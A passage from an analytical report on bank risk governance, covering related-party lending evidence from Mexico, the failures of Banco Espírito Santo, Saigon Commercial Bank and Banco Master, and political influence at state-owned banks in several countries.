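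The studies are also hard to compare because they measure risk differently. Measures based on share prices can make a state bank look safe because investors expect the state to rescue it. Risk-weighted assets rise when a bank sells government bonds and lends to businesses, which may be what a developing economy needs. Figures for bad loans and provisions depend on the bank's honesty. A risk officer who makes the bank admit its losses will increase reported bad loans, at least at first, so the bank will appear riskier just as its risk governance improves. A more independent risk officer at Yes Bank might well have had that effect.

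Finally, the effect of a risk committee may differ between banks. A committee that serves shareholders faithfully would restrain reckless managers at one bank and encourage timid ones at another. It might change nothing where a controlling owner chose the managers and agrees with them. The average effect could therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on the mix of banks in the sample.

The American evidence deserves the most weight because the law, not the banks, decided which banks had to change. It shows that requiring a bank to create a risk committee has little detectable effect on its risk, at least for medium-sized banks under strong supervision. There is little reason to expect a better result where an owner can choose the committee's members. The evidence that ownership changes what a risk committee or risk officer achieves is weak. The most-cited contrast, between state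 and private banks in Asia, mostly disappears on a close reading.

### A study that would isolate the owner's effect

A better study would combine the American design with good data on owners. It would need a country with both controlled and widely held banks, and a new law that requires a committee or strengthens the risk officer. Before the law took effect, researchers would trace each bank's ultimate owner, as Caprio and colleagues did, and record which banks already complied. They would also keep data on banks that later failed or merged.

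The table gives invented figures for how the share of bad loans might change after such a law, in percentage points.

| | Already complied | Had to change | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely held banks | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1.0 |
| Banks with a controlling owner | -0.5 | -0.7 | -0.2 |

The first column captures everything else that happened in those years, such as economic growth. Subtracting it gives the effect of the law within each group. In this example, the law reduces bad loans by 1 point at widely held banks and by 0.2 points at controlled ones, so the benefit is 0.8 points smaller at banks with a controlling owner. Laeven and Levine found that capital rules were associated with less risk at widely held banks and more risk at banks with a large owner, so such differences are worth looking for.

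The comparison would still not prove that the owner was responsible, because controlled banks tend to be smaller and are more common where courts are weak. Researchers would have to compare banks of similar size in the same country. They could also study changes of control. If a founder dies unexpectedly and the heirs sell to many small investors, the bank may keep the same committee and risk officer for a while. If the officer's objections then start to succeed more often, the loss of the founder's control is the most likely explanation. Such cases are rare, and a founder's death disrupts a bank in other ways, so researchers would need to collect cases from many countries.

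Both tests would be much more convincing with records of how many loans the risk officer opposed, how many of those the bank made anyway, who overruled the officer, and how the loans turned out. Supervisors could collect these records in confidence and let researchers study them without naming the banks. The reports that the RBI has proposed on loans made against the risk officer's advice would be a start, and India has state-owned, founder-led and widely held banks under one supervisor. But the Indian rules would apply to commercial banks all at once, so the only comparison group would be banks that already had similar practices.

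The main obstacle to comparing banks by type of owner is that there are too few of them. Measuring how much an effect differs between two equal groups of banks takes about four times as many banks as measuring the average effect with the same precision. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had too few banks near the $50 billion threshold even without dividing them by owner. A single country is unlikely to have enough, so several supervisors would probably have to pool their data.

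## Loans to the owner's own businesses, and three banks that failed

The property developer whose $180 million loan the chief risk officer opposed has no business ties to the family that controls the bank. If the family owned the development company, the head of the family would have a stronger reason to get the loan approved, because she could gain from it even if the company never repaid it. Related-party loans are loans to a bank's owner, its directors or businesses they control. They are the most direct form of the self-dealing that López-Puertas Lamy suspected at family banks.

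### Why an owner can gain from a bad loan

Suppose the owner at the top of the earlier pyramid, who has 26 percent of the bank's cash-flow rights, gets the bank to lend 10 to a company she owns outright, and the company does not repay. She keeps the 10 through the company, and her share of the bank's loss is 2.6, so she gains 7.4. If the bank has little equity, the loan costs her less, because the deposit insurer bears part of the loss.

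| | Bank has 10 or more of equity | Bank has 8 of equity | Bank has 2 of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's company keeps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Owner loses on her bank shares | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Other shareholders lose | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Deposit insurer loses | 0 | 2 | 8 |

At a bank with enough equity, the owner is tempted here only because of the control gap, which did not affect her choice of loans in the earlier example of risk-shifting. If she owned every share, she would gain 10 as a borrower and lose 10 as a shareholder. But at a bank with only 2 of equity, even a sole owner would come out 8 ahead.

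She can also profit from a loan that her company repays in full. If the company pays 4 percentage points less than the market rate on its loan of 10, it saves 0.4 a year, while her share of the bank's lost interest is only about 0.1.

*Related Lending* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Zamarripa, 2003) analysed when a bank's owner would let her company repay its loan from the bank. The details here come from the 2002 working paper of the same title. In the model, an owner whose company defaults loses only her shares in the bank, because creditors have little legal protection. Suppose her company owes the bank 2. In a good year the bank has 11 of equity, as it did with the safe loans in the earlier example. Her 26 percent stake is worth 2.9, more than the debt, so she has the company repay. In a recession the bank's other borrowers default, and the bank would fail even if her company paid. Her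 shares are then worthless either way, so the company keeps the money. Loans to an owner's companies therefore tend to go bad when the bank most needs them repaid.

The model also gives the point at which she stops. She keeps moving loans to her company until

β × φ′ = α × (R_U − R_R) + β × R_R

Here α is her share of the bank's profits and β is her share of the company's. φ′ is the part of the next dollar that she can extract after the cost of arranging to avoid repayment. R_U and R_R are the bank's expected repayments per dollar lent to unrelated borrowers and to her company, respectively. The left side is her gain from one more dollar. The right side is her share of the profit the bank gives up, plus her share of the company's expected repayment.

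With α = 0.26, β = 1, R_U = 1.05 and R_R = 0.80, the right side is about 0.87. She keeps lending to her company as long as she can extract more than 87 cents from the next dollar lent. If she owned the whole bank, the right side would be 1.05, and she would not lend to the company, because she cannot extract more than the amount lent.

### How these loans stay out of the committee's reports

A risk committee usually sees related-party loans as a list of only those loans that someone at the bank has labelled as related, so an owner who wants to hide a loan has to keep it from being labelled.

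One way to hide loans to the owner is to use a nominee borrower, a person or company that takes out the loan and passes the money to the owner. Suppose a family's bank has lent 4 to the family's known companies and another 40 to ten companies registered in the names of employees and friends. The risk committee's report shows related loans of 4 and ten apparently unconnected customers. Each of the ten loans is within the bank's limit for a single borrower. But if they all depend on the family's finances, they will probably default together.

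Layered funds let a bank report a loan to its owner's company as an investment. The bank buys a stake in a fund, which invests in a second fund, which puts the money into the company. A borrower in trouble eventually misses a loan payment, which a risk officer can see, but a fund owes the bank no scheduled payments. The value of the stake depends on the fund manager's estimate, so a loss can stay hidden for much longer.

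Two bank owners can also have their banks lend to each other's companies, so the loans don't appear on either bank's list of loans to its own owner's businesses. La Porta and colleagues report that audits of some bankrupt Mexican banks found this arrangement, and that some bankers may have lent to companies controlled by front men.

A risk officer who checks more than a loan's label has a reasonable chance of noticing such loans. A borrower with almost no revenue, or one that pays its interest out of new loans from the same bank, deserves a closer look. But the officer needs the staff and authority to examine loan files.

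### Related and unrelated loans in Mexico

Mexico had sold its commercial banks to private investors by 1992, mostly families that already controlled industrial companies. In December 1994 the peso collapsed, and a deep recession followed. La Porta and colleagues, one of whom worked at the country's banking regulator, obtained data on individual loans from 17 banks that held 93 percent of the banking system's assets.

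They began with the 300 largest loans at each bank. About 20 percent of that lending at the end of 1995 went to related parties. They then drew a random sample of about 90 borrowers from each bank's 300 loans, half of them related parties where there were enough, and followed the loans until December 1999.

| | Related borrowers | Unrelated borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average real interest rate (floating-rate peso loans) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
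| Loans with collateral | 53% | 84% |
| Loans with a personal guarantee | 48% | 66% |
| Loans in default | 66% | 37% |
| Average recovery on bad loans | 27% | 46% |

Related borrowers paid lower interest rates, pledged less collateral and defaulted far more often than other borrowers. After La Porta and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, profitability and debt, related borrowers still paid about 4 percentage points less interest and were about 33 percentage points more likely to default. If all the loans had been the same size, these banks would have recovered roughly 49 pesos of every 100 lent to related borrowers, compared with 79 for other borrowers.

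The banks were most generous to the borrowers closest to the banks' controlling owners. Among related borrowers, individuals and privately held companies paid lower interest rates than listed companies, although they defaulted much more often, on 77 percent of their loans. The model predicts this because an owner usually holds a larger share of a private company than of a listed one.

The timing fits too. In 1993, related parties accounted for 14 percent of large loans at banks that later failed or needed a rescue, and 10 percent at banks that survived. The share rose by 13 percentage points at the weaker banks before they changed hands, mostly in their final year, but by only 3 points at the survivors. Many owners lost their banks in the crisis but kept their industrial companies.

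Boards did little to prevent this. At Banco Serfin, the third-largest bank, 11 of the 44 directors were related to each other by blood or marriage, and related parties had 12 of the 20 largest loans to private borrowers. A majority of a bank's board had to approve large loans to related parties, but no rule stopped directors from voting on loans to their own companies. Serfin would have had trouble forming a board committee whose members had no stake in its decisions.

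### The case that owners know their borrowers best

Defenders of related-party lending argue that a banker who helps run a company knows more about it than any loan officer could learn from its accounts, and can stop a bad project early. On this view, related borrowers pay less because they are safer, and a ban would deny credit to good companies in countries where reliable accounts are scarce.

The low interest rates in Mexico are consistent with this argument, but the defaults are hard to reconcile with it. A defender could reply that the crisis was exceptional, and that it hurt related companies more because they lost the bank that understood them. La Porta and colleagues tested part of this reply by comparing borrowers who got their first loan before the peso's collapse with those who got it afterwards. If the collapse had ruined otherwise sound companies, the later borrowers should have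 defaulted much less often. Their default rate was 75 percent, compared with 79 percent for the earlier borrowers.

Evidence from other periods better supports the defenders of related lending. *Related Lending and Economic Performance* (Maurer and Haber, 2007) examines Mexican banks between 1888 and 1913, when related-party lending was also widespread. It finds little sign that credit went to the wrong companies, even though the period included a financial crisis and a government-organised rescue. Maurer and Haber argue that related lending leads to looting only where nobody has a good reason to monitor the directors.

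Cull, Haber and Imai (2011), in *Related lending and banking development*, reached a similar conclusion with data on 74 countries from 1990 to 2007. Few countries publish how much their banks lend to related parties, so they built an index of how freely each country allowed close ties between banks and other companies. On average, the index was not associated with credit growth. In a country with a fairly weak rule of law, moving from the strictest score to the most permissive was associated with private credit growing 6.8 percentage points more slowly. The same change was associated with credit growing 4.8 points faster in a country with a fairly strong rule of law. These figures are rough because the index measures what the law permitted rather than actual lending.

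Mexico in the 1990s had weak protection for creditors, overstretched supervisors and a deposit insurer that covered all deposits equally, so it was close to the worst setting for loans to bank owners' own businesses. The working paper by La Porta and colleagues called such lending a manifestation of looting, while the published version limited the claim to "some important settings". But many banks with a controlling owner operate in countries with similar problems, where the Mexican evidence is a better guide than the history of banks in rich countries.

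### Banco Espírito Santo

Banco Espírito Santo (BES) was one of Portugal's largest banks when it failed in August 2014. The Espírito Santo family controlled it through a chain of holding companies, and Ricardo Salgado, a family member, had run the bank for more than two decades. The company at the top of the chain, Espírito Santo International, also owned much of the family's other business and was deeply in debt.

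BES lent to the family's companies, and its branches also sold those companies' short-term debt to ordinary customers, who then carried the risk directly. A risk officer who measured only BES's own loans would have missed that risk. Espírito Santo International had also left about €1.3 billion of debt out of its accounts. It stood above the bank in the pyramid, so a risk committee at BES had no authority over it.

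The Bank of Portugal, which supervised BES, had the family's holding companies examined and knew by late 2013 that they were in serious trouble. It ordered BES to separate itself from them and stop increasing its exposure, but Salgado stayed in charge until July 2014. Later that month BES reported a loss of €3.6 billion for the first half of the year, and the Bank of Portugal said that management had acted against its orders. Part of the loss came from letters in which BES promised to protect certain holders of the group's debt. An executive can sign such a letter without applying for a loan, so a credit committee or risk officer might never have had the chance to object.

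On 3 August 2014 the Bank of Portugal moved the sound part of the business to a new bank, Novo Banco, which received €4.9 billion from a resolution fund financed mostly by a state loan. The supervisor had found the problem months before the collapse and given sensible orders, but it had left the person with the most reason to disobey them in charge of carrying them out.

The main criminal trial has been running for two years and the court expects it to end in July 2027 (Godinho and Rosa, 2026, *Caso BES. Julgamento entra na reta final e arguidos suíços arriscam multas*), so the accusations in it remain unproven. In separate cases, one court convicted Salgado in 2022 of breach of trust over money from a company in the group, and another acquitted him in July 2026 of bribing a former vice-president of Banco do Brasil. Prosecutors plan to appeal the acquittal (RTP, 2026, *Ministério Público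 vai recorrer da absolvição de Ricardo Salgado de corrupção*), and neither verdict settles who was responsible for the failure of BES.

### Saigon Commercial Bank

Unlike BES, whose owner was well known, Saigon Commercial Bank (SCB) in Vietnam appeared to have no controlling owner. Vietnamese law capped an individual's stake at 5 percent, and the property developer Truong My Lan officially held slightly less than that. In April 2024 a court in Ho Chi Minh City found that she had controlled more than 90 percent of the shares through other people and companies.

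Most of the checks described so far fail when the owner is hidden. A bank cannot label a loan as related if its records do not show the borrower's link to the owner. A director can appear independent of large shareholders because the register lists none. Lan held no executive post, so a rule that protects the risk officer from the chief executive would not have applied to her.

The court found that she had placed loyal managers in the bank and had it lend to a network of shell companies. Prosecutors put her borrowing at 93 percent of the bank's total lending. The managers who approved the loans almost certainly noticed so large a share going to her, and the court convicted many of them along with her. A risk committee could probably have done little at a bank whose management worked for the borrower.

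The outside checks also failed. International audit firms had approved SCB's accounts in the years before it collapsed. The State Bank of Vietnam, which supervised SCB, sent inspectors, but the head of the inspection team took $5.2 million in bribes to conceal their findings. The court sentenced her to life in prison. After the authorities arrested Lan in October 2022, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the State Bank took control of SCB.

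The court convicted Lan of embezzling about $12.5 billion and sentenced her to death. An appeal court upheld the sentence in December 2024, but in 2025 Vietnam abolished the death penalty for embezzlement, which reduced her sentence to life in prison. In a newer case that has not yet reached a verdict, prosecutors have indicted the former chairman of the company BMC and several former SCB leaders over losses of almost 20 trillion dong, according to Phan's *Cựu chủ tịch Công ty BMC bị truy tố vụ thất thoát* (2026). Investigators say that Lan broke lending rules in this case too, but she does not face new charges because a court has already tried her for it, according to Dân trí's *Vai trò của bà Trương Mỹ Lan đối với khoản thiệt hại* (2026).

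SCB still exists, but it had closed dozens of branches in three months and had ten offices left by October 2026, according to VnExpress' *Đóng cửa liên tục, ngân hàng SCB chỉ còn 10 điểm* (2026).

### Banco Master and the state bank that tried to buy it

Daniel Vorcaro was the controlling owner and chief executive of Banco Master, a Brazilian bank that grew quickly by selling insured certificates of deposit. Brazil's central bank liquidated it on 18 November 2025 and gave its reasons in a filing, which bne IntelliNews described in *Brazil Central Bank details reasons for Banco Master liquidation* (2026). Master held 22.9 million reais in compulsory reserves but was required to hold 2.53 billion, and it had less than a tenth of the cash it needed to repay investors. The central bank also cited serious irregularities, with evidence of crimes that affected the value of Master's assets.

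Police allege that Vorcaro led a scheme to create false loan portfolios that made Master look better capitalised than it was (O Popular, *PF faz nova operação contra Vorcaro em investigação de fraude*). They also describe a scheme that raised money, placed it in funds and then diverted it (Matos, 2026, *Caso do Master ganha novos capítulos com operação Compliance Zero*). A document on the website of the Senado Federal, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, similarly claims that in Vorcaro's earlier dealings a cascade of linked funds, with money from municipal pension schemes, hid risks and diversions.

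If the loan portfolios were false, the usual reports to a risk committee would not have revealed it, because limits and stress tests are applied to the recorded loans without checking that they exist. Somebody would have had to pick borrowers at random and confirm that they existed and owed the money. An internal or external auditor can do that more easily than a committee, provided the owner does not choose the sample.

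A buyer of the loans can also check them. Banco de Brasília (BRB), which the government of Brazil's Federal District controls, bought portfolios from Master worth 12.2 billion reais. The Rio Times' *Brazil Police Arrest State Bank President for $28M in Bribes* reports investigators' allegations that BRB noticed "relevant inconsistencies" in the portfolios, and that its president, Paulo Henrique Costa, and its finance chief knowingly went ahead in June 2025. Investigators also allege that Vorcaro bribed Costa with six luxury properties worth 146.5 million reais. Police arrested Costa in 2026. If the allegations are true, BRB's checks found the problem and its management overruled them.

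BRB had also agreed in March 2025 to buy a large stake in Master itself, but the central bank vetoed the deal in September. The veto kept BRB from taking on the rest of Master's losses, though it came about three months after BRB bought the loans.

Bloomberg's *Brazil’s Central Bank Was Warned for Years of Banco Master Risks* (2025) reports that the deposit insurer, the FGC, sent the central bank several letters warning about Master's fast growth and opaque assets, and that executives at Brazil's largest banks raised the same concerns. The large banks had money at stake as the FGC's main backers, but they also competed with Master for deposits, so the central bank had some reason to treat their complaints with caution. The central bank says it had tracked Master's situation since the first half of 2024. It still took well over a year to close the bank, and Master could keep taking insured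 deposits in the meantime.

That delay was probably expensive. Master's failure left the FGC owing about 41 billion reais to 1.6 million creditors, according to Monitor do Mercado's *Resgate do Banco Master será o maior da história do FGC*. This was about twice the inflation-adjusted cost of its previous largest rescue. The Brazilian Report's *Central Bank liquidates another institution, deepening Master fallout* put the bill for Master and the banks linked to it at 51.8 billion reais ($9.9 billion) by February 2026.

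The central bank then had to defend the liquidation. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public bodies for Congress, ordered an urgent inspection and raised the possibility of measures against the central bank. Bloomberg's *Brazil Audit Court Backs Off Threat Over Master Liquidation* (2026) reports that the court's president backed down in January 2026 and said that only the Supreme Court could reverse the liquidation. A supervisor that expects this kind of challenge may wait for very strong evidence before it closes a well-connected owner's bank.

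Vorcaro also allegedly tried to influence the people who could stop him. Police accuse him of arranging sham consulting contracts with former central bank officials, according to *Banco Master Owner Arrested for Allegedly Obstructing Probe* (Gamarski, Carvalho and Piovesana, 2026). A police report also seems to contain evidence of potentially illegal payments to the Supreme Court justice who first led the case, the law firm Covington writes in *Brazil's Banco Master Scandal and Why It Matters for Foreign Investors* (2026).

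No court had ruled on Vorcaro's guilt by early December 2026. Police first arrested him in November 2025, a judge released him with an ankle monitor about a month later, and police arrested him again in March 2026. Police rejected his second offer of a plea deal in June (Martinez, 2026, *Banco Master Founder's Second Plea Deal Rejected by Police*). The Supreme Court will probably not take up the case until 2027 (DOL, 2026, *STF deve analisar caso Banco Master somente em 2027*). By 4 December, its president, Edson Fachin, had refused eleven requests for release from Vorcaro and others under investigation (Gullino, 2026, *Vorcaro e outros investigados no escândalo do Master sofrem derrotas em série*).

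### What the failures have in common, and what they leave out

At all three banks, the figures that a risk committee normally sees left out important information. At BES, that information was in the accounts of the family's holding companies. At SCB, it was who really owned the borrowers and the bank itself. At Master, if the police are right, it was whether the loans existed. At any of these banks, a committee could have carefully compared reported loans with the bank's limits and still missed the main danger. Finding it required tracing money and ownership beyond the bank. Supervisors can often demand records from an owner's other companies, while a risk officer usually has to ask the owner.

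Supervisors also had the advantage that the owner could not vote them out, but they were still not reliable. The Bank of Portugal and Brazil's central bank both knew of serious trouble well before the banks failed, and both left the owner's side in charge while they dealt with it. In Vietnam the owner bribed the inspectors. The FGC has the best record of the outside bodies in these cases, and it was also the one that would have to pay if Master failed.

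As with Yes Bank, investigators looked into these three banks because things went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often related-party lending ruins a bank. If, for example, nine out of ten failed banks had lent heavily to their owners, but so had nine out of ten surviving banks, such lending would not help anyone predict which banks fail.

Cull points out in the World Bank's *Lending to Bank Insiders* that research on related lending also has this problem, whichever side it takes. Researchers who see such lending as looting mostly use loan records that became available because a government had taken over failed banks, while researchers who defend it mostly use the archives of old banks, which exist because those banks lasted. Maurer and Haber's study is less open to this objection than most because the period it covers includes a crisis.

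La Porta and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including banks that survived and by comparing related and unrelated loans from the same banks. The surviving banks also lent to their owners, and related parties still had about 13 percent of the large loans in 1997. A sudden increase in such loans at a weak bank is therefore a better warning for a supervisor than their presence alone.

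## Banks controlled by governments

A government can control a bank with the same share of votes as a family, but the minister who casts those votes does not own the shares. Suppose a state holds the 60 percent stake in the bank from the earlier example, and its finance minister chooses the board. The developer now wants the $180 million to build homes in a constituency that the governing party could lose. If the loan goes bad, the treasury bears 60 percent of the shareholders' loss. The minister loses no personal wealth, because the minister controls 60 percent of the voting rights but has no personal cash-flow rights.

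Governments mostly control banks through appointments. A ministry, a cabinet committee or a ruling party selects the chair and the chief executive, and then seldom needs to give orders about particular loans. A government can also gain from loans that lose money. If a developer pays 4 percent interest on a $180 million loan that is risky enough to warrant 6 percent, the subsidy is $3.6 million a year. The minister would have to ask parliament for that money if it came from the budget, but few people will notice that the bank earned slightly less.

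A government can usually rescue its bank with public money, so it has less reason than a private owner to worry about losing the bank through risky lending. Depositors and other creditors know the government can do this, so they have little reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest as the risks grow. The bank therefore loses an early warning that its lending has become dangerous.

### Where a risk committee could object

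The risk committee at a state bank could object to the interest rate on a housing developer's loan without judging whether the homes are good policy. It could compare the rate with what the bank charges other borrowers with the same credit score. It could also ask the board to set a limit on lending to one region, or to account for policy loans separately, so that the government either pays for the subsidy openly or gives it up.

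Members of a government-controlled bank's risk committee have reasons to stay quiet. Some may be civil servants whose next post depends on the ministry that controls the bank. Others may believe that an elected government is entitled to decide what its bank is for. The board can also include cheap housing loans in the bank's risk appetite statement. A loan to a housing developer may then breach no limit, so the risk officer has nothing to escalate. Even when staff do raise a problem, managers can ignore it, as investigators allege happened at Brazil's state-controlled BRB.

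### Cheaper loans from Italian state banks

A state bank may earn low profits because politicians misuse it, because it serves borrowers whom private banks neglect, or because its managers work less hard. To separate these explanations, Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, looked at the prices of individual loans in Italy, where state banks held 58 percent of banking assets in 1995.

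The study covered credit lines from 85 banks between 1991 and 1995. If a company borrowed from both a state bank and a private one in the same year, Sapienza compared the two interest rates. Otherwise she matched it with a company of similar size that was in the same industry and region and had the same credit score, which all the banks could see. Other things equal, state banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less, or €44,000 a year on a €10 million loan.

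The discount did not go mainly to companies that private banks had turned away. Among companies that borrowed from both kinds of bank, the average discount was 0.28 points for the largest fifth and 0.16 for the smallest. It was also larger in the poorer south (0.45 points) than in the north (0.18), which could reflect either regional aid or political patronage.

The clearest evidence of political influence on lending came from the party affiliations of the banks' chairs. Until 1993, a committee appointed the heads of state banks, and each party's influence on it depended on the party's strength in Parliament. The committee filled 72 posts on a single day in October 1992. Sapienza identified the chair's party at 36 banks. These banks charged lower interest rates in provinces where that party had more votes, even when she compared rates only within the same national bank. The largest party's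 share of the vote ranged from 7 percent in Bolzano to 52 percent in Avellino. The estimates imply that a bank whose chair belonged to this party charged 0.09 percentage points less in Avellino than in Bolzano.

That pattern is hard to explain without politics. But even between these extremes, the difference is only about a fifth of the average discount, so most of the discount could have other causes. A risk officer at one of these banks could have checked for the pattern by sorting loans by province and credit score. The committee receiving the results would have reported to a board whose chair owed the job to a political party.

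### Farm loans before Indian elections

India's states must hold elections every five years, on different schedules, so Cole (2009), in *Fixing Market Failures or Fixing Elections?*, could compare lending in states that were due to vote with lending in those that were not. The data covered 412 districts and 32 elections between 1992 and 1999. Farm lending by government-owned banks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in an election year, while private banks showed no such cycle.

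More of the additional lending went to closely contested districts. In election years, a district that the ruling party had won or lost by 15 percentage points in the previous election received 5 to 6 percent less farm credit than one where the result had been very close. In other years, the margin made no difference. After the election, overdue farm debt fell by about a quarter in districts that the ruling party had won by 15 points, which suggests that banks were writing off its supporters' loans. Cole found no increase in farm output from the election-year lending, though that estimate is imprecise and uses only 106 districts.

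These politicians had no votes in the banks, which belonged mainly to the central government. Much of their influence probably came through committees of bankers and officials that set lending targets in each state. The members of these committees typically changed when the state government did. A rule that restrained only the banks' owner would not have limited the politicians' influence through these committees.

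Ordinary reports to a risk committee would also not have revealed the lending. The average farm loan in 1996 was about $220, and farm loans made up about 17 percent of government-owned banks' lending. A 10 percent increase in farm credit would therefore have added only 1.7 percent to a typical bank's loans. To see a problem, the committee would have needed lending figures for each district alongside election dates.

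Election lending can also harm borrowers who don't receive it. Kumar found in *Risk Sharing Through Debt* that more credit for farmers before elections meant less for manufacturers, who then cut production. Kumar compared Indian states with and without upcoming elections between 1999 and 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *Who benefits and who suffers from politically based lending*. Kumar also presents evidence that this lending left farmers with too much debt and contributed to a costly bailout in 2008.

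### Board members at German public banks

Much of the trouble at Germany's large state banks in the 2007–2008 crisis came from complex securities, so cheap loans to voters are a poor explanation for it. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the country's 29 largest banks, 13 of them state-owned. After adjusting for bank size, losses and write-downs up to September 2008 were on average three times as large at the state-owned banks as at the others.

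Hau and Thum collected the biographies of all 593 members of the banks' supervisory boards, which in Germany oversee the executives. They scored each member on 14 questions about education, management and finance, such as whether the person had ever worked in a bank. Members at state-owned banks had much less experience in finance and management, and banks whose boards knew less about finance lost more. State-owned banks paid their executives only about 10 percent less, so the researchers doubt that these banks simply could not afford good managers.

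They then used the number of politically appointed members to predict each board's financial competence, and found that the predicted competence was also linked to losses. This supports a causal effect only if political appointees affect losses solely through their inexperience. They might also push a bank to expand, or make its managers more confident of a rescue. Such confidence would have been reasonable, since the Landesbanken, regional banks that mostly belong to German states and local savings banks, received almost €9 billion from their public owners between 1991 and 2005.

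Germany has since required supervisory board members to have the knowledge and experience their work demands. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, repeated the scoring for 2023 at the 17 banks that remained. Most scores had risen slightly, but public banks were still far behind private ones in finance and management experience. The supervisor had rejected very few candidates since 2010, and they considered the requirement too vague to give it much power to do so.

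### Chairmen at the Spanish cajas

Spain's cajas were savings banks without shareholders. Local and regional governments appointed a substantial share of their board members, alongside representatives of depositors, employees and founders. In *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, Cuñat and Garicano (2010) asked why some cajas had lent so much more to property developers than others had, and why bad-loan rates at the cajas in mid-2009 ranged from less than 2 percent to more than 7 percent.

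Bad loans had no clear link to the role of political parties on the board, but were much more closely linked to the chairman's background. They were about 1 percentage point higher where the chairman had no banking experience, about 1 point higher where he had no postgraduate education, and about 0.8 points higher where he had previously held elected office. These differences are large, given that bad loans averaged 4 to 5 percent.

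The weak result for boards depends partly on one bank. Cuñat and Garicano left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which reported 17.3 percent bad loans after the Bank of Spain took it over, because they thought the central bank had applied stricter accounting. When they included it, cajas that gave politicians the board seats meant for other groups did much worse. The figures also date from early in the crisis. Santos (2014) points out that the property boom had hidden both bad loans and flaws in the cajas' governance. Spain reformed that governance in 2010. According to LSE's *Addressing significant hidden factor behind Spain's failed banks*, a senior official credited this research with helping to make the cajas' boards more professional and independent. By 2012 the cajas had almost disappeared.

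Both countries' results suggest that a state could improve its banks' risk committees by appointing people who understand banking. Barry and colleagues' finding about minority directors with financial training also supports this. Competence would have helped most with the German losses, which politicians presumably did not want. It would help less with an election-year loan, because an expert who sees the problem may not object if they owe their seat to the minister.

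### China, India and Singapore

The three countries place different bodies between the government and its banks.

| | China's largest banks | India's public sector banks | Singapore's DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the state's shares | Mainly Central Huijin, a state investment company, and the finance ministry | The central government | Temasek, a state investment company |
| Who picks the risk committee | The board, whose leaders the Communist Party selects | The board, most of which the government appoints | The board |
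| Who can dismiss the risk officer | The board by law, the Party in practice | The board, which must inform the central bank | The bank, though the supervisor must approve a successor |
| Record | No recent failures, but new public capital in 2025 | Very high bad loans in 2018, low by 2025 | Low bad loans, serious technology failures in 2023 |

### China's party committees

A Chinese state bank has a party committee alongside its board, made up mostly of the bank's own executives. The chair of the board is usually the committee's secretary, and the chief executive its deputy secretary, according to Yang (2019), in *Crouching Tigers and Hidden Dragons on the Great Wall Street*. At the five largest banks, the Party's Central Organization Department chooses the executives and then notifies the bank, whose board almost always approves. If the Party wants to remove an executive, it usually has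 the person resign, so the board does not have to use its legal power of dismissal.

ICBC, China's largest bank, lists Wang Jingwu in its 2025 annual report as chief risk officer, executive director and senior executive vice president. He also sits on the risk committee, so he helps oversee his own work, although he attended only three of its six meetings in person. The committee shrank from eight members at the start of 2025 to six by December, with three independent members at both times. The other members in December were Wang, a director from the finance ministry and one from Central Huijin. An independent director chairs the committee, in line with the Basel guidance, but it lacks the independent majority that the guidance also recommends.

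Wang is a very senior risk officer by rank, which counts for much in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. The post can also lead to the top, since ICBC's chairman, Liao Lin, once held it. But the Party decides who is promoted, which gives an ambitious risk officer a reason not to oppose lending that it favours. This pressure need not be secret or improper, since according to the annual report the board "actively served the key national strategies".

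Committee structures vary among the large banks. China Construction Bank's *Corporate Profile*, which dates from an earlier chairman's tenure, describes a risk committee with an independent chair and an independent majority. If Yang is right that the Party chooses the executives at both banks, this difference matters less than it seems.

Chinese officials have sometimes blamed a bank's failure on too little party control. In 2019 the authorities took over Baoshang Bank, a regional lender with a private controlling owner. A central bank official wrote that its party committee had long been "one only in appearance", according to China Banking News. A stronger committee might well have restrained a private owner, but it would not protect a bank from making loans that the Party itself wanted.

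China's largest banks have avoided failure in recent years, but they have had state support. In 2025 the finance ministry provided 500 billion yuan of new capital to four large state banks. A study of 20 Chinese banks between 2008 and 2016, reviewed by Hau and colleagues, found that boards with more experience of financial markets were associated with higher returns, and politicised boards with lower efficiency.

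### India after the Nayak report

In 2014 an RBI-appointed committee led by the banker P. J. Nayak recommended that the Indian government transfer its bank shares to a new Bank Investment Company. The company and the banks' boards would then have taken over appointing top executives. The government never created the company. Instead, in 2016 it set up a Banks Board Bureau to recommend candidates. In 2022 it replaced the bureau with a similar body that also covers state insurers. A cabinet committee still makes the final decision. In October 2025 the government opened some of the top posts to candidates from private banks.

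At India's nationalised banks, shareholders other than the government elect up to three directors, and the law excludes the government from the vote. This resembles the separate vote that Bebchuk and Hamdani recommend, but the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation is often among the largest of these shareholders.

The risk officer at an Indian government-controlled bank has the same formal protection as one at a private bank, including the rule that the bank must tell the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) if it removes the officer early. This rule involves an outside body, although the government that controls the bank also appoints the RBI's governor.

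Bad loans at public sector banks fell from almost 15 percent of lending in March 2018 to less than 3 percent in March 2025. The new way of choosing executives probably explains only a small part of the fall. In the years around the peak, the government put about 3 trillion rupees into these banks, the banks wrote off many old loans, and a 2016 bankruptcy law made it easier to recover money from large borrowers. Repeating Cole's comparison for elections since 2016 would be a better test of whether political influence has declined.

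### Singapore's stake in DBS

Temasek belongs to Singapore's finance ministry and owns a little less than 30 percent of DBS, the country's largest bank. That makes the state a controlling owner by the 20 percent threshold many studies use. Temasek says it leaves business decisions to the boards and managers of the companies it invests in, and the government says it treats Temasek the same way. Singapore's elected president must approve the appointment or removal of Temasek's directors. In August 2025 Temasek announced that it would split into three investment companies from April 2026, one of which would hold its large Singaporean businesses.

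DBS's board selects the risk committee from among its non-executive directors. If the bank dismissed its chief risk officer, its supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), would have to approve the replacement. This addresses a weakness in the protections described earlier, because an owner who removes a difficult officer cannot be sure of installing a friendlier one. But MAS is also part of the state, and a minister chairs its board, so the Basel Committee's concern about states that both own and supervise a bank applies to Singapore as well.

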